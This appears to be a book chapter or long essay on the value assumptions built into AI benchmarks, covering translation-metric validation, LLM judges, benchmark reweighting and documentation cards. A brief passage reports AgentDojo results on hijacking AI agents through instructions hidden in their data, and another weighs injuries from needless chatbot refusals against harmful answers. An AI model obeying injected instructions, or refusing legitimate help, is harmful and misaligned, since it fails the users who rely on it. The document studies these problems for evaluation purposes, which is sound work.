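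The audit still has to begin with a theory. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik could define learning as improvement through experience, whatever the mechanism, and a system that matched a human's progress would then have passed fairly. Kalaitzidis replies that they appealed to traditions that reject this view. He reasonably charges their paper with inconsistency, but a designer who never mentioned those traditions could accept his whole argument and keep the tests. The traditions are also partly incompatible with one another. Kalaitzidis says that, taken seriously, they undermine the idea of a single autonomous learner, in which case a benchmark of autonomous learning would have nothing to measure.

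Kalaitzidis expects auditors to disagree about theories and treats that disagreement as a finding. The audit therefore produces conditional claims, such as "if learning requires live feedback, this benchmark can't detect it". An auditor can use such a claim to show that a test is bad to anyone who accepts the theory. But auditing the theory would require a standard for theories of learning, and that standard would need an audit too. Even an auditor who settled on a theory would not have shown that machines should learn autonomously.

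Kalaitzidis says people should reject the method if ordinary benchmarks predict how systems behave in genuinely new conditions at least as well as benchmarks designed through the audit. The paper offers candidate tests but leaves that comparison to later work. The comparison would let rival theorists check more than each other's definitions, but only if they first agreed on which behaviour in the new conditions counts as learning.

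## Judging benchmarks by human judgement and real outcomes

Checking benchmarks against something that isn't a benchmark might reveal a fault they all share, which comparing them with one another can't do. Such an *outside criterion* can be expert judgement or a later event, and supporters of this approach hold that the regress ends there. Anyone can see whether it rained, much as nobody doubted whether Harrison's laser was working. If one benchmark predicts which chatbot will help a hospital's patients and another doesn't, the hospital has a reason to prefer the first that doesn't depend on a third benchmark.

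To run the check, an evaluator scores several systems on each benchmark, measures the criterion for the same systems, and calculates how well each benchmark's scores agree with the criterion. Suppose that in a pilot, chatbots A, B, C and D resolve 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% of patients' problems. One benchmark ranks them A, B, D, C, which puts five of the six pairs in the right order. Another ranks them B, D, A, C and gets three pairs right, the number expected by chance. The hospital should trust the first benchmark if it wants a chatbot to resolve patients' problems.

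### How translation researchers rank their metrics

For nearly two decades, translation researchers have checked automatic metrics, which are programs that score translations, against human judgement. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) collects translations from many systems, has people rate them, and ranks the metrics by how well their scores agree with the ratings. Developers then use the top-ranked metrics to build and compare their next systems.

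*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) covers 48 metrics, 16 language pairs and about 20 translation systems per pair. For 14 of the pairs, raters marked errors and then scored each translation from 0% (broken) to 100% (perfect). For the other two, raters classified the errors, and a formula deducted one point for a minor error and generally five for a major one. With a five-point deduction, a translation with one major error scores lower than one with four minor errors, but it would score higher if the deduction were three points. The human standard therefore has its own version of *k*, which sets how much one kind of error counts relative to another.

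Organisers also have to choose a statistic to measure agreement, and the choice can change which metric wins. In this invented example, two metrics score five translation systems.

| System | Human score | Metric P | Metric Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| 2 | 80 | 86 | 65 |
| 3 | 82 | 84 | 70 |
| 4 | 84 | 82 | 75 |
| 5 | 86 | 80 | 80 |
| Pearson correlation with human scores | | 0.99 | 0.76 |
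| Pairs of systems in the right order | | 40% | 100% |

P scores the terrible system lowest and ranks the four good ones in reverse order, but the terrible one is so far from the rest that it dominates the correlation. In *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, Shayegh and Kazemi (2026) credit Mathur and colleagues with demonstrating this problem in 2020. WMT later turned to *pairwise accuracy*, the share of pairs in the right order, and in 2024 to *soft pairwise accuracy*, which also takes account of the statistical confidence in each ordering. If the *p*-value for one system being better than another is 0.45 from the human ratings and 0.55 from the metric, the two orderings differ only over a near tie. Pairwise accuracy may count that as a complete miss, while the soft version gives 0.9 out of 1. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024), which introduced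 the soft version, found that it gives more stable results when there are fewer systems or ratings.

The statistics for single sentences have changed too. *Ties Matter* (2023) reports that WMT usually compared translations of the same sentence with one another, but pooled all translations in 2021 and used three groupings in 2022. With pooling, a metric can do well just by recognising hard sentences, which most systems translate badly, even if it can't tell which translation of a sentence is best.

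Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, rank translation metrics by the share of human ratings each one saves. They apply a metric to many translations, have people rate a few, and use those ratings to correct the metric. The share saved is roughly the square of the correlation between the metric's and the raters' score differences. A correlation of 0.6 saves 36% of the ratings, and so does one of −0.6, because a metric that reliably scores the worse translation higher is still informative to someone who knows to reverse it. On six WMT datasets, this ranking differed substantially from those based on statistics that compare whole systems.

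Gao and colleagues defend their statistic by showing that it separates more pairs of metrics (412 of 465 on one dataset, against 306 for soft pairwise accuracy) and gives steadier rankings. Their comparison adds another level of evaluation, because it evaluates ways of evaluating evaluations. They don't claim that this comparison settles which statistic to use, since the statistics have different meanings and uses.

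In the 2025 round, large language models were best at identifying the better translation system, but on single passages they did worse than three older baselines, YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore, which compare a translation with one by a professional. Lavie and colleagues call this result surprising and don't yet have a full explanation. The passages came from a set chosen to be difficult, and raters saw only the half on which the translation systems differed most, so the ranking is weak evidence of how the methods compare on easy text.

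### Meaning against fluency

A translation can fail on *adequacy*, by changing the meaning, or on *fluency*, by reading badly. WMT's human judgements count both, but the balance between them depends on which systems take part. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) showed that whichever quality varies more among the systems dominates the human ranking, so metrics sensitive to that quality rank higher.

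Shayegh and Kazemi describe the balance between adequacy and fluency by β, the variance of the systems' adequacy scores divided by the sum of the adequacy and fluency variances. If adequacy has a standard deviation of 3 points across the systems and fluency 1 point, β is 9/10. If the organisers drop the systems that make the most errors of meaning, and adequacy's standard deviation falls to 1 point while fluency's stays the same, β falls to 1/2. A different metric may then rank first, even though nobody has changed the raters' instructions or decided that fluency matters more.

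Shayegh and Kazemi control the balance by giving the systems unequal weights, staying as close to equal weighting as the chosen β allows. As β changed, the ranking of several popular metrics changed repeatedly on Chinese–English data from 2023 but was mostly stable on English–German data from 2024. They first hoped to remove the bias in the choice of systems, but gave up because nobody knows the true mix of translation systems in the world. They recommend that users write a few pairs of translations, one slightly more faithful and the other slightly more fluent, decide which they prefer for their purpose, and set β to match. A publisher of drug leaflets and a publisher of novels could then correctly choose different metrics as best from the same ratings.

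Developers who use the results may have to set this balance again. *North Small Translate* (2026), about a translation model from the company Cohere, cites the 2025 round and the team's own checks as reasons for using GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge. The judge scores adequacy and fluency separately, and the team averages the two. A system that scores 90 for adequacy and 70 for fluency averages 80, so it loses to one that scores 78 and 86 and averages 82. If adequacy counted for two thirds, the first system would win by 83 to 81. The WMT results support the choice of judge but do not justify the equal weights.

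*CompactQE*, by Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues, reports that some metrics now agree with human raters better than the raters agree with one another when comparing whole systems. These metrics use open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Machine Translate's published programme for the 2026 conference lists WMT findings subtitled "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators".

A metric can agree with human raters more closely than they agree with each other. If each rater's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and two raters' scores correlate at 0.64, then each rater's scores correlate at 0.8 with the true quality. A metric that measured true quality perfectly would therefore correlate at 0.8 with either rater. But a metric can also get a high correlation by sharing the raters' mistakes, such as overrating smooth prose.

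### Checking AI judges

For open-ended questions, evaluators often use a language model as the judge. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) proposed asking the model which of two answers is better, or having it score a single answer, because human ratings are slow and expensive. Evaluators usually defend a judge by how often it agrees with people, which was about 85% of the time on MT-Bench.

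A percentage like this can mislead when one verdict is much more common than the other. If the judge and the human raters each accept 90% of answers, they would agree on 82% by chance. *Cohen's kappa* (κ) corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, so 85% agreement here gives a κ of only 0.17. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested a judge on answers from two question-answering datasets and found κ between 0.17 and 0.36 with human raters, compared with 0.69 between the raters themselves. When most of the worked examples in the judge's instructions were acceptances, the judge became more lenient but didn't agree better with people. Examples that were mostly rejections didn't make it stricter, though that conclusion rests on only two sets of examples.

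A judge's errors distort scores in a predictable way. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the formula. If a share θ of a model's answers are good, and the judge accepts a share *q*₁ of good answers and rejects a share *q*₀ of bad ones, the measured score is

θ*q*₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*₀).

If the judge accepts 90% of good answers (*q*₁ = 0.9) and rejects 80% of bad ones (*q*₀ = 0.8), a model with a true score of 50% gets 55% and one with a true score of 90% gets 83%. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 28, but the ranking stays the same. The ranking may change if the judge is more lenient with one model. Suppose X's true score is 80% and Y's is 78%, and the judge rejects 80% of X's bad answers but only 60% of Y's, perhaps because Y writes in the judge's style. X then scores 76% and Y 79%.

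Evaluators can correct the distortion by estimating *q*₁ and *q*₀ from answers that people have also labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that the number of labels needed for this correction to reliably reduce the bias grows with 2*q*/(2*q* − 1)², where *q* is the judge's accuracy on both kinds of answer. By that formula, a judge that is right 55% of the time needs about 40 times as many labels as one that is right 90% of the time.

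### The limit on what an AI judge can save

Judging is hardest with new models, which may be better than the judge. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that an accurate judge can then rank models in exactly the reverse order. Suppose a judge knows the answers to 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions. Model P answers those 80 and 5 others correctly, and model Q answers the same 80 and 15 others correctly. P agrees with the judge on 95 questions, including 15 that both get wrong, while Q agrees on 85. If the judge's answers are used as the key, P scores 95% and Q 85%, but their true scores are 85% and 95%.

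High agreement doesn't rule this out. If a judge agrees with the truth on a share *r* of a model's answers, its estimate of the model's score can be off by up to 1 − *r* in either direction. With 85% agreement, two models are guaranteed to be ranked correctly only if their scores differ by more than 30 points. To guarantee the correct ranking of models two points apart, agreement would have to be above 99%.

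The remedy is to combine many automatic scores with a few human ones, as Gao and colleagues do for translation. Suppose the judge accepts 82% of 10,000 answers. On another 400, which experts have also labelled, the judge accepts 83% and the experts 76%. The evaluator subtracts this 7-point difference from 82% and estimates the true score at 75%. This estimate is unbiased, and the correction matters a great deal, at least for translation. When Gao and colleagues used an AI metric called GEMBA alone, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference between systems only about 30% of the time.

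Dorner and colleagues asked how many expert labels such a method can save. They proved that, for yes-or-no verdicts, an unbiased method can reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. They also proved that ρ² is at most 1/2 if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model it is judging. In that case, the judge can at best halve the number of labels needed, for example from 1,000 to 500.

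Counting mistakes helps explain why. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong and the judge makes at least 100 mistakes. If the judge catches *c* of the model's errors, it misses 100 − *c*, so it must also reject at least *c* correct answers. At most half of its rejections are therefore right. In the best case, it rejects 200 answers, 100 of them rightly. Then ρ² is about 0.44, and 1,000 expert labels combined with the judge's verdicts give as precise an estimate as 1,800 expert labels alone.

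Tests on MMLU and MT-Bench agreed with the theory. With yes-or-no verdicts, the gain exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MMLU it was often well below two. Letting the judge express uncertainty increased the gain somewhat, but it stayed below two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5. Those models are now old, but the theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the model under test, so the limit still applies to a better judge if the models it tests have improved as much.

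The limit doesn't apply when judging is easier than answering. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model can make a set of expert labels as useful as one up to four times its size, and a proof checker needs almost no expert labels. Dorner and colleagues point out that the limit also applies to poorly instructed human raters. The limit rests on the assumption that the experts' labels are correct.

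### When raters disagree for good reasons

That assumption is doubtful for many of the questions people most want to ask about AI. *EuroExec* (2026), which tests models on decisions that European executives face, argues that human evaluation is the best method for open-ended tasks but concedes that another group of evaluators would produce different numbers. Some of these differences are noise, as when a tired rater misses an error, but others arise because raters value different things. Evaluators commonly treat both kinds as noise, and the rate of agreement doesn't distinguish them.

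Suppose two groups of raters choose between a blunt answer and a cautious one to each of many medical questions. In the first group, everyone would prefer the blunt answer on reflection, but each rater mistakenly picks the cautious one 20% of the time. In the second, 80% of the raters always prefer the blunt answer and 20% always prefer the cautious one. In both groups, two raters picked at random agree 68% of the time, and the majority of nine raters picked at random chooses the blunt answer about 98% of the time.

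An evaluator could find out which group they have by asking the same people again. Raters who slip at random would repeat their earlier choice only 68% of the time, while raters with settled views would always repeat theirs. WMT collects two judgements of most translations, and Lavie and colleagues use the agreement between them to measure how difficult the task is. But low agreement between different people could come either from difficulty or from different ideas of a good translation, since one careful rater may read for the plot and another for the style.

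In the first group, the single "correct" label is a better guide than any one rater, and the dissenting ratings are mistakes that more raters would cancel out. In the second, the label records only what the majority prefers. A chatbot that is always blunt scores 100% and one that is always cautious scores 0%, though they satisfy 80% and 20% of the raters. If most of the minority have the illness in question, a designer might think theirs are the views that should count. Nobody can tell from the stored label that there was a choice about whose views to use, and an AI judge that always matches the label appears to make no mistakes.

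### Scores and results in use

People can also like an answer that does them no good, which is a reason to look at what happens after they act on it. Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, cite Alaa and colleagues (2025), who found that MedQA scores correlate only weakly with models' clinical performance. A hospital choosing a model for clinical work therefore has little reason to rely on MedQA rank. MedQA may still be a good test of medical knowledge, since a model can answer textbook questions correctly and still handle a patient's record badly.

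Comparing a benchmark with real outcomes is harder than comparing it with raters' judgements. A hospital might use chatbot X in its emergency department, where it resolves 70% of cases, and chatbot Y in a routine clinic, where it resolves 90%. If X would resolve 95% of the routine cases and Y would resolve 60% of the emergencies, X is better at both jobs but has the worse record. Assigning patients to the chatbots at random would fix this, but some patients would get the worse chatbot.

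Small samples are also a problem, because few organisations put many models to the same use. With five models, a benchmark unrelated to the outcome still has about a 4% chance of a rank correlation of 0.9 or more with it. If an evaluator tries 20 unrelated benchmarks, and their rankings are independent, the chance that at least one reaches that level is about 57%. The evaluator should therefore test the benchmark it selects on models that were not used to select it.

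Someone has to choose which outcome to use, even when outcomes can be measured perfectly, just as WeatherBench's users have to decide which forecasting errors matter most. A hospital could judge chatbots by deaths within a month, quality of life after five years or cost per patient, and a different benchmark might best predict each one.

### Fitting a benchmark to a preference

Gutierrez and colleagues change a benchmark to fit the criterion rather than choosing among benchmarks. Their method, BenchAlign, keeps the questions of existing benchmarks but learns a new weight for each question from a ranking that the benchmark is supposed to reproduce.

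Suppose model A answers only the first two of three questions correctly and model B only the third. If each question has a weight of 1, A leads by 2 to 1. If users prefer B, BenchAlign assigns a penalty of ln(1 + e^(*s*ᴬ − *s*ᴮ)), where *s*ᴬ and *s*ᴮ are the two scores. The penalty here is 1.31. Changing the weights to 0.5, 0.5 and 2 puts B ahead by 2 to 1 and lowers the penalty to 0.31. BenchAlign adjusts the weights to reduce the total penalty over all pairs of training models. Weights can be negative, so a model can lose marks for a correct answer.

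Gutierrez and colleagues used results for 4,364 models on 21,065 questions from five benchmarks. The table covers a test in which the method learned only from models below 30 billion parameters and then ranked larger ones. It shows how often the new weights put two models in the preferred order. The middle column gives the result for the best single task out of 52. The names in brackets are the programs that supplied the preferences.

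| Target | Equal weights | Best single task | BenchAlign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness (ArmoRM) | 60.5% | 67.8% | 76.5% |
| Helpfulness (GPT2) | 47.7% | 60.6% | 63.7% |
| Honesty (ArmoRM) | 61.8% | 69.2% | 77.3% |
| Honesty (DPA) | 60.9% | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Complexity (ArmoRM) | 60.9% | 66.6% | 71.8% |
| Verbosity (ArmoRM) | 54.1% | 59.4% | 57.3% |

For helpfulness and honesty, the gains are substantial and carry over to models larger than any used to develop the method. The preferences themselves are less impressive, and less external to benchmarks than they sound, because they are scores from *reward models*, programs trained to predict ratings, for the tested models' answers to prompts from a sixth benchmark. The ratings behind the honesty target came from GPT-4. Gutierrez and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may not capture how much people's preferences differ, and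 the two rows for helpfulness suggest that the choice of reward model matters.

The new benchmark can predict scores well without testing the quality it is named after. In one experiment, Gutierrez and colleagues predicted physics scores from six unrelated or loosely related tasks. A request for a rap that avoids certain words got one of the largest weights, while some geometry problems got a weight of almost zero. Such weights may reflect patterns shared by chance among the models used to fit them, and they could stop predicting well when developers build models differently.

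BenchAlign has no way to distinguish a good target from a bad one, so whoever sets the target decides whether wordiness is good. Verbosity was hard to predict for larger models, but when Gutierrez and colleagues held out 10% of the models regardless of size, BenchAlign raised the share of correctly ordered pairs from 52.5% to 76.7%. An editor who dislikes wordy answers could reverse the target, much as someone could reverse the scoring of a safety benchmark, and BenchAlign would favour terse models just as accurately.

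Gutierrez and colleagues themselves raise a further objection, that it is unclear why anyone needs the benchmark if a reliable preference ranking already exists. One answer is that the benchmark can rank new models that nobody has rated yet. In their tests, doing so took about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions, though 20 well-chosen models could have been enough if someone had known which to pick. The approach also worked poorly when the original questions had little relation to the target.

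### Who would accept the criterion

People who accept an outside criterion can use it to rank benchmarks. Suppose the supporters of benchmarks H and R disagree about needless refusals but both want to prevent injuries, and a trial gives these results per 100,000 users.

| | Injuries from harmful answers | Injuries from refusing to help | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious chatbot (favoured by H) | 2 | 9 | 11 |
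| Helpful chatbot (favoured by R) | 5 | 3 | 8 |

If every injury counts the same, the helpful chatbot is better, and R predicts the H supporters' own criterion better than H does. But many people think it worse to cause an injury than to fail to prevent one. If an injury from a harmful answer counts as *w* injuries from a refusal, the total is 2*w* + 9 for the cautious chatbot and 5*w* + 3 for the helpful one, so the cautious chatbot is better once *w* exceeds 2. Both sides can accept every number in the table and still disagree about *w*. Because of the trial, their dispute is now about injuries rather than chatbots' answers, which may make it easier to discuss. They will agree on which chatbot is better only if they both put *w* on the same side of 2.

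Sometimes they don't need to agree on *w*. If the helpful chatbot's answers had caused only 2 injuries, it would have done at least as well on both counts, and anyone who wanted fewer injuries of either kind would have preferred it. A narrow purpose can also make agreement on *w* unnecessary. People who disagree about style in translated novels can still agree that a translated drug leaflet has failed if patients take the wrong dose.

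People may also accept a criterion without sharing the values behind it if they think it was chosen fairly. Before the trial, the two sides could agree to let a panel of patients set *w*. The losing side could then treat the result as binding without changing its view of refusals. This works only if both sides accept the panel, and they may disagree about who should sit on it. Supporters of R might want people whom a chatbot has turned away, while supporters of H might want people whom a chatbot has hurt.

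## What benchmark designers can do about value assumptions

Before designers can argue about who should set a weight, they have to say what they are measuring, and many don't. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189 papers. A small language model narrowed those to 522, and 29 experts reviewed these and kept 445. For each benchmark, an expert answered 21 questions about what it measured, how it measured it, and what its designers claimed.

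About 78% of the benchmarks defined the quality they measured, but nearly half of those definitions covered disputed concepts such as harmlessness. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. These percentages depend partly on the experts' judgement. When the team had 46 of the papers reviewed twice, agreement beyond chance averaged 0.52, where 1 would be perfect.

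Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations: define the quality, measure nothing else, choose representative tasks, report the weaknesses of reused data, guard against leaked answers, use statistics, analyse errors, and justify the claim to validity. They turn these into a checklist and want designers to publish it with a reason for each item they skip. Most items concern how well designers carry out a test. A few bear on values, such as stating what the definition leaves out, describing the raters, and reporting how far raters disagree instead of a single "correct" label. Their review shows how often designers follow such practices, but doesn't test whether benchmarks built this way predict anything better.

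### Naming the test and its use

The easiest remedy is to name accurately what a benchmark measures. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems that its designers described as useful for probing "informal reasoning ability". Bean and colleagues judge it generally valid as a test of grade-school mathematics, but ask for more clarity where people read the score as a measure of logical reasoning. By the same standard, MLCommons could call an AILuminate grade a rate of rule-breaking answers to scripted prompts.

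Buyers may still treat such a rate as a measure of safety, so designers should also state the intended use. *BetterBench*, a rating system for benchmarks by Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, gives an early MLCommons safety test as an example. The test's designers specified an adult chatting in English with a general-purpose assistant in Western Europe or North America. They also described three kinds of user: a typical adult, an unsophisticated person with bad intentions, and an adult at risk of harm.

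*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) proposes a card on which designers list what they assume about where people will use a model. One entry is whether the benchmark treats the model's output as the final decision. Suppose model X is wrong 10% of the time and model Y 6%, but a doctor who checks the answers catches 80% of X's mistakes and only 20% of Y's, because Y's are more plausible. X then leaves 2% of patients with a wrong answer, and Y leaves 4.8%. A benchmark that tests the models alone ranks Y first, even though a hospital where doctors check every answer should prefer X.

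Giving a benchmark a precise name and stating its intended use can end a dispute between people who mean different things by "reasoning" or "safety". It can also help a buyer see that the test doesn't suit their purpose. It doesn't resolve a disagreement between two hospitals that have the same use in mind but differ about which mistakes are worse.

### Recording the theory and the judges

In May 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, a US charity, withdrew a helpline chatbot called Tessa because it had given users weight-loss advice. In *Theory Trace Card*, Karimi-Malekabadi, Abdurahman and colleagues (2026) use this case to argue that a high score on an empathy test shows little unless the test's designers explain what they mean by empathy. Their card has four parts, shown here for two invented tests.

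| Part of the card | Empathy test | Moral reasoning test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theory | Empathy consists of sharing feelings, telling oneself from others, taking another's perspective and regulating emotion | Morality rests on care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity |
| What the test covers | Taking another's perspective | Fairness |
| Task and scoring | Name a speaker's emotion from a short description, and match a fixed label | Choose the fair action in a scenario, and match people's answers |
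| Limits | Leaves out the other three components, and the labels may reflect Western assumptions | Merges two ideas of fairness, and may not apply across cultures |

The last entry matters because an answer key can contain a value judgement. Suppose two people earn $100 together and one did 70% of the work. An equal split gives each person $50, while a split proportional to work gives them $70 and $30. Both count as fairness under the theory on the card, so a designer whose answer key has only the equal split has made a value judgement. The card includes a warning that the test merges the two ideas, but it has no entry for which one the designer preferred or why.

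Designers who follow *Evaluation Cards* (2026) report who built the test, whom they consulted, whom it affects, and which ethical assumptions influenced their choice of questions and metrics. Johnson also recommends a written inventory of assumptions. One assumption behind the benchmark based on the World Values Survey was that people's survey answers reflect their values. Such records would fill some of the gaps that Nayeem and Rafiei's audits found.

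*Evaluation Cards* also includes a positionality statement, in which designers describe the background and commitments that may have influenced them. Reuel and colleagues left such statements out of their ratings to avoid pressuring people to reveal sensitive personal information. Designers can avoid most of this problem by describing their decisions instead of themselves. For example, readers of AILuminate's results learn more from its rule that allows demeaning someone for their political affiliation than they would from knowing its designers' political views.

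Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues accept that two people may fill in the same card differently, and they don't use it to decide between theories. Filling it in also doesn't involve checking whether a system could pass without the ability being tested, as Kalaitzidis's audit does. They provide completed cards for several existing benchmarks, but they don't test whether people who see a card interpret scores more carefully. The card is most useful when people argue about a score without noticing that they hold different theories.

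### Showing what the weights do

If designers publish separate scores, readers can check whether a disagreement about weights affects the ranking. Qin and Tong (2026) did this for AgentDojo, which tests whether attackers can hijack an AI agent with instructions hidden in its data, in *What Does an Evaluation License?*. The table shows the attack success rate (in percent, lower is better) under five ways of counting the same outcomes.

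| Way of counting | Claude 3.5 | Gemini 2.0 | GPT-4o-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As published | 1.1 | 20.8 | 27.2 |
| All runs pooled | 1.1 | 14.1 | 27.2 |
| Average over groups of tasks | 1.5 | 26.7 | 30.7 |
| Taking account of success at the user's own task | 1.3 | 32.0 | 19.7 |
| Worst group of tasks | 3.8 | 66.7 | 57.1 |

Claude ranks first in every row, but Gemini and GPT-4o-mini swap places in the last two. Qin and Tong therefore recommend reporting the winner, the full order and the stable pairs separately. A buyer who only wants the safest of the three can ignore the dispute about counting. Someone still has to decide which methods are reasonable. Qin and Tong accept only the first two for their main analysis, and the whole order is the same under both.

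Other evaluations vary the weights directly, with very different results. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on investment banking tasks, no model moved more than one place when the weights in the scoring guide changed. *FinTrace* (2026), a test of financial tasks, takes a plain average of nine metrics. A language model judges six of them, so its ratings make up two thirds of the score. Giving the six judged metrics and the three calculated ones half the weight each changed the order of only one of the 78 pairs of models.

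*Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026) measures how readily models change their manner of speaking when prompted. The same four models rank highest under every scoring rule tried, but which of them comes first depends on the weights. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) ranks language models on how well they imitate survey respondents. When only two of its five components count, the new ranking has a correlation of just 0.50 with the original. Yet a conventional statistical model fitted to the same respondents beats every language model under all the weightings tried. One fitted to other respondents ties with the best language model under the default weights, but clearly loses under weights that favour what language models do well.

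If a ranking stays stable when the weights change, that shows the choice of weights made little difference within the range tested, not that the weights are right. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026), which also rates benchmarks, includes a check that varies how much present difficulty counts relative to how soon models are likely to reach the maximum score, and the ranking barely changes. This check doesn't test whether difficulty should count towards a benchmark's health at all.

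Readers also need the underlying records. Qin and Tong examined 124 evaluations in Inspect Evals, a large public collection, and found that 110 lacked the evidence needed to reconstruct a published claim. Most had working code, but rerunning it with today's models produces new data, which can't show whether the old conclusion depended on a scoring rule.

### Letting other people set the weights

Designers can let users set the weights. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) describes an interface for data from LMArena, a website where people compare models' answers. Users choose which kinds of question matter to them and see how the ranking changes. In a small study based on interviews and observation, the interface helped people think about their own needs. This approach works well for a buyer choosing alone, but a public body that has to publish one grade needs a way to combine many people's weights.

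Waggoner (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Adaptive Utility-Weighted Benchmarking*, proposes one based on *conjoint analysis*, a method from market research. People choose between imaginary products, and an analyst infers from their choices how much each feature matters to them. Someone who is indifferent between a filter with 5 misses and 90 wrongful blocks and one with 10 misses and 40 wrongful blocks must think 5 misses are as bad as 50 blocks, so their *k* is 10. The overall weight of metric *m* is then

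*w*(*m*) = Σ *a*(*h*) · *w*(*h*, *m*), summed over all groups *h*,

where *w*(*h*, *m*) is the weight that group *h* gives the metric and *a*(*h*) is the importance of the group.

Suppose customers set *k* at 2, the security team sets it at 20, and both groups matter equally. The result depends on how the analyst puts their weights on a common scale.

| Common scale | Customers (miss : block) | Security (miss : block) | Average | Combined *k* | Better filter |
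| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each group's weights add up to 1 | 0.67 : 0.33 | 0.95 : 0.05 | 0.81 : 0.19 | 4.25 | A |
| A wrongful block always counts as 1 | 2 : 1 | 20 : 1 | 11 : 1 | 11 | B |

Both scales describe each group's preferences correctly. The second gives the security team more influence, because a group with extreme views can pull the average further. An analyst who thought the only political question was how important each group is could accidentally decide the outcome when choosing a scale.

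Waggoner's method of calculating weights also needs fixing. It measures a feature's importance by adding up the values people place on all its levels, such as 5, 10 and 20 misses. Analysts often set these values so that they add up to zero, which would give every feature zero importance. The difference between the values of the best and worst levels would be a better measure. The framework is purely theoretical so far, and testing it would help with such faults.

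It also lets the weights change as people's preferences change, which makes scores harder to compare over time. If a model scores 80 on one metric and 60 on another, moving from equal weights to 70% and 30% raises its total from 70 to 74, even though the model hasn't improved. Designers could avoid confusion by also publishing each year's results under the old weights.

It is harder to decide who chooses the groups and their importance. Waggoner mentions population size and institutional priority as possible bases for a group's importance, but a group could rank high on one and low on the other. *The Benchmark Trap* lists many groups with a stake in evaluations, including engineers, buyers, regulators, journalists, and the annotators who write and label the questions. Reuel and colleagues interviewed policymakers, researchers, benchmark developers, and people who develop or use models. A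 patient whose hospital uses a chatbot doesn't clearly belong to any of these groups.

Daniel Stufflebeam, a US specialist in evaluating education programmes, met this problem when the Marine Corps asked his team to assess its system for rating personnel. *The Metaevaluation Imperative* (Stufflebeam, 2001) describes two panels that discussed each stage of the work. One had 11 generals, four colonels and a sergeant major, and the other had about 20 members of different ranks. High-ranking officers, all promoted under the system being reviewed, dominated the panels, and every panel member worked around Washington. Stufflebeam's team had to persuade the generals to allow surveys and visits elsewhere to hear from other marines. Benchmark designers who consult only successful model developers risk the same bias.

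### Keeping rival benchmarks

Unlike a company that needs one filter, a research field doesn't have to settle on one verdict. *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) argues that when one standard dominates, ideas that do badly by it may disappear before anyone finds out what they are good for. Around 2000, for example, a rival method called support vector machines outperformed neural networks on the benchmarks of the day, so most researchers turned to it. Neural networks survived because a few people kept working on them.

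Lotfi and colleagues think the danger is greatest for safety and alignment, because people have to work out together what counts as a safe or aligned system, and a popular early benchmark could settle that question before they have finished. Whether a photograph shows a bird, by contrast, doesn't depend on who is asking. The contrast is less sharp than Lotfi and colleagues suggest, since even the ranking of two theorem provers depended on how much weight algebra was given, but people do agree much more about birds than about alignment.

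They propose that a conference score papers by several standards, such as novelty and benchmark results, and accept the best under each. The conference would also treat strong disagreement among reviewers as a possible sign of a new idea. Benchmark designers could apply the same approach to AI systems by maintaining both H and R, the two safety benchmarks from earlier, and publishing the leaders on each.

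Keeping the standards separate isn't neutral either, because it favours papers that do very well by one standard over papers that do fairly well by all of them. Suppose paper X scores 9 for novelty and 3 for results, Y scores 3 and 9, and Z scores 7 and 7. A conference with two places that ranks papers by their average score will accept Z and one of the others. If it instead takes the best paper by each standard, it will accept X and Y and reject Z.

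The historical evidence is limited because every example is an idea that survived. Lotfi and colleagues concede that nobody can observe the ideas a field has lost, and compare the case for variety to conservation, where people protect many species without knowing which will prove essential. They also cite mathematical models in which scientists who share results less widely take longer to agree but are more likely to be right. These are good reasons to keep some variety, but they don't show how much a field should give up for it, since protecting unpopular ideas also means protecting many bad ones.

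Rival benchmarks keep a dispute about values open and visible, which is useful when neither side has a decisive argument. But they also let a company advertise only the results that favor its model. A regulator could prevent this by requiring companies that publish one result to publish the others.

### Hiring a critic

Designers seldom list assumptions they haven't noticed, so an outsider needs to review any statement of their value assumptions. Scriven advised choosing a "smart enemy", and his own work gives this advice some support. Stufflebeam reviewed Scriven's plan for evaluating a programme for young children, for $100, and saw that it would miss anything that happened outside the classroom. Scriven revised the plan and found the main effects on the playground. A critic of a safety benchmark could similarly ask what happens to the users a chatbot turns away.

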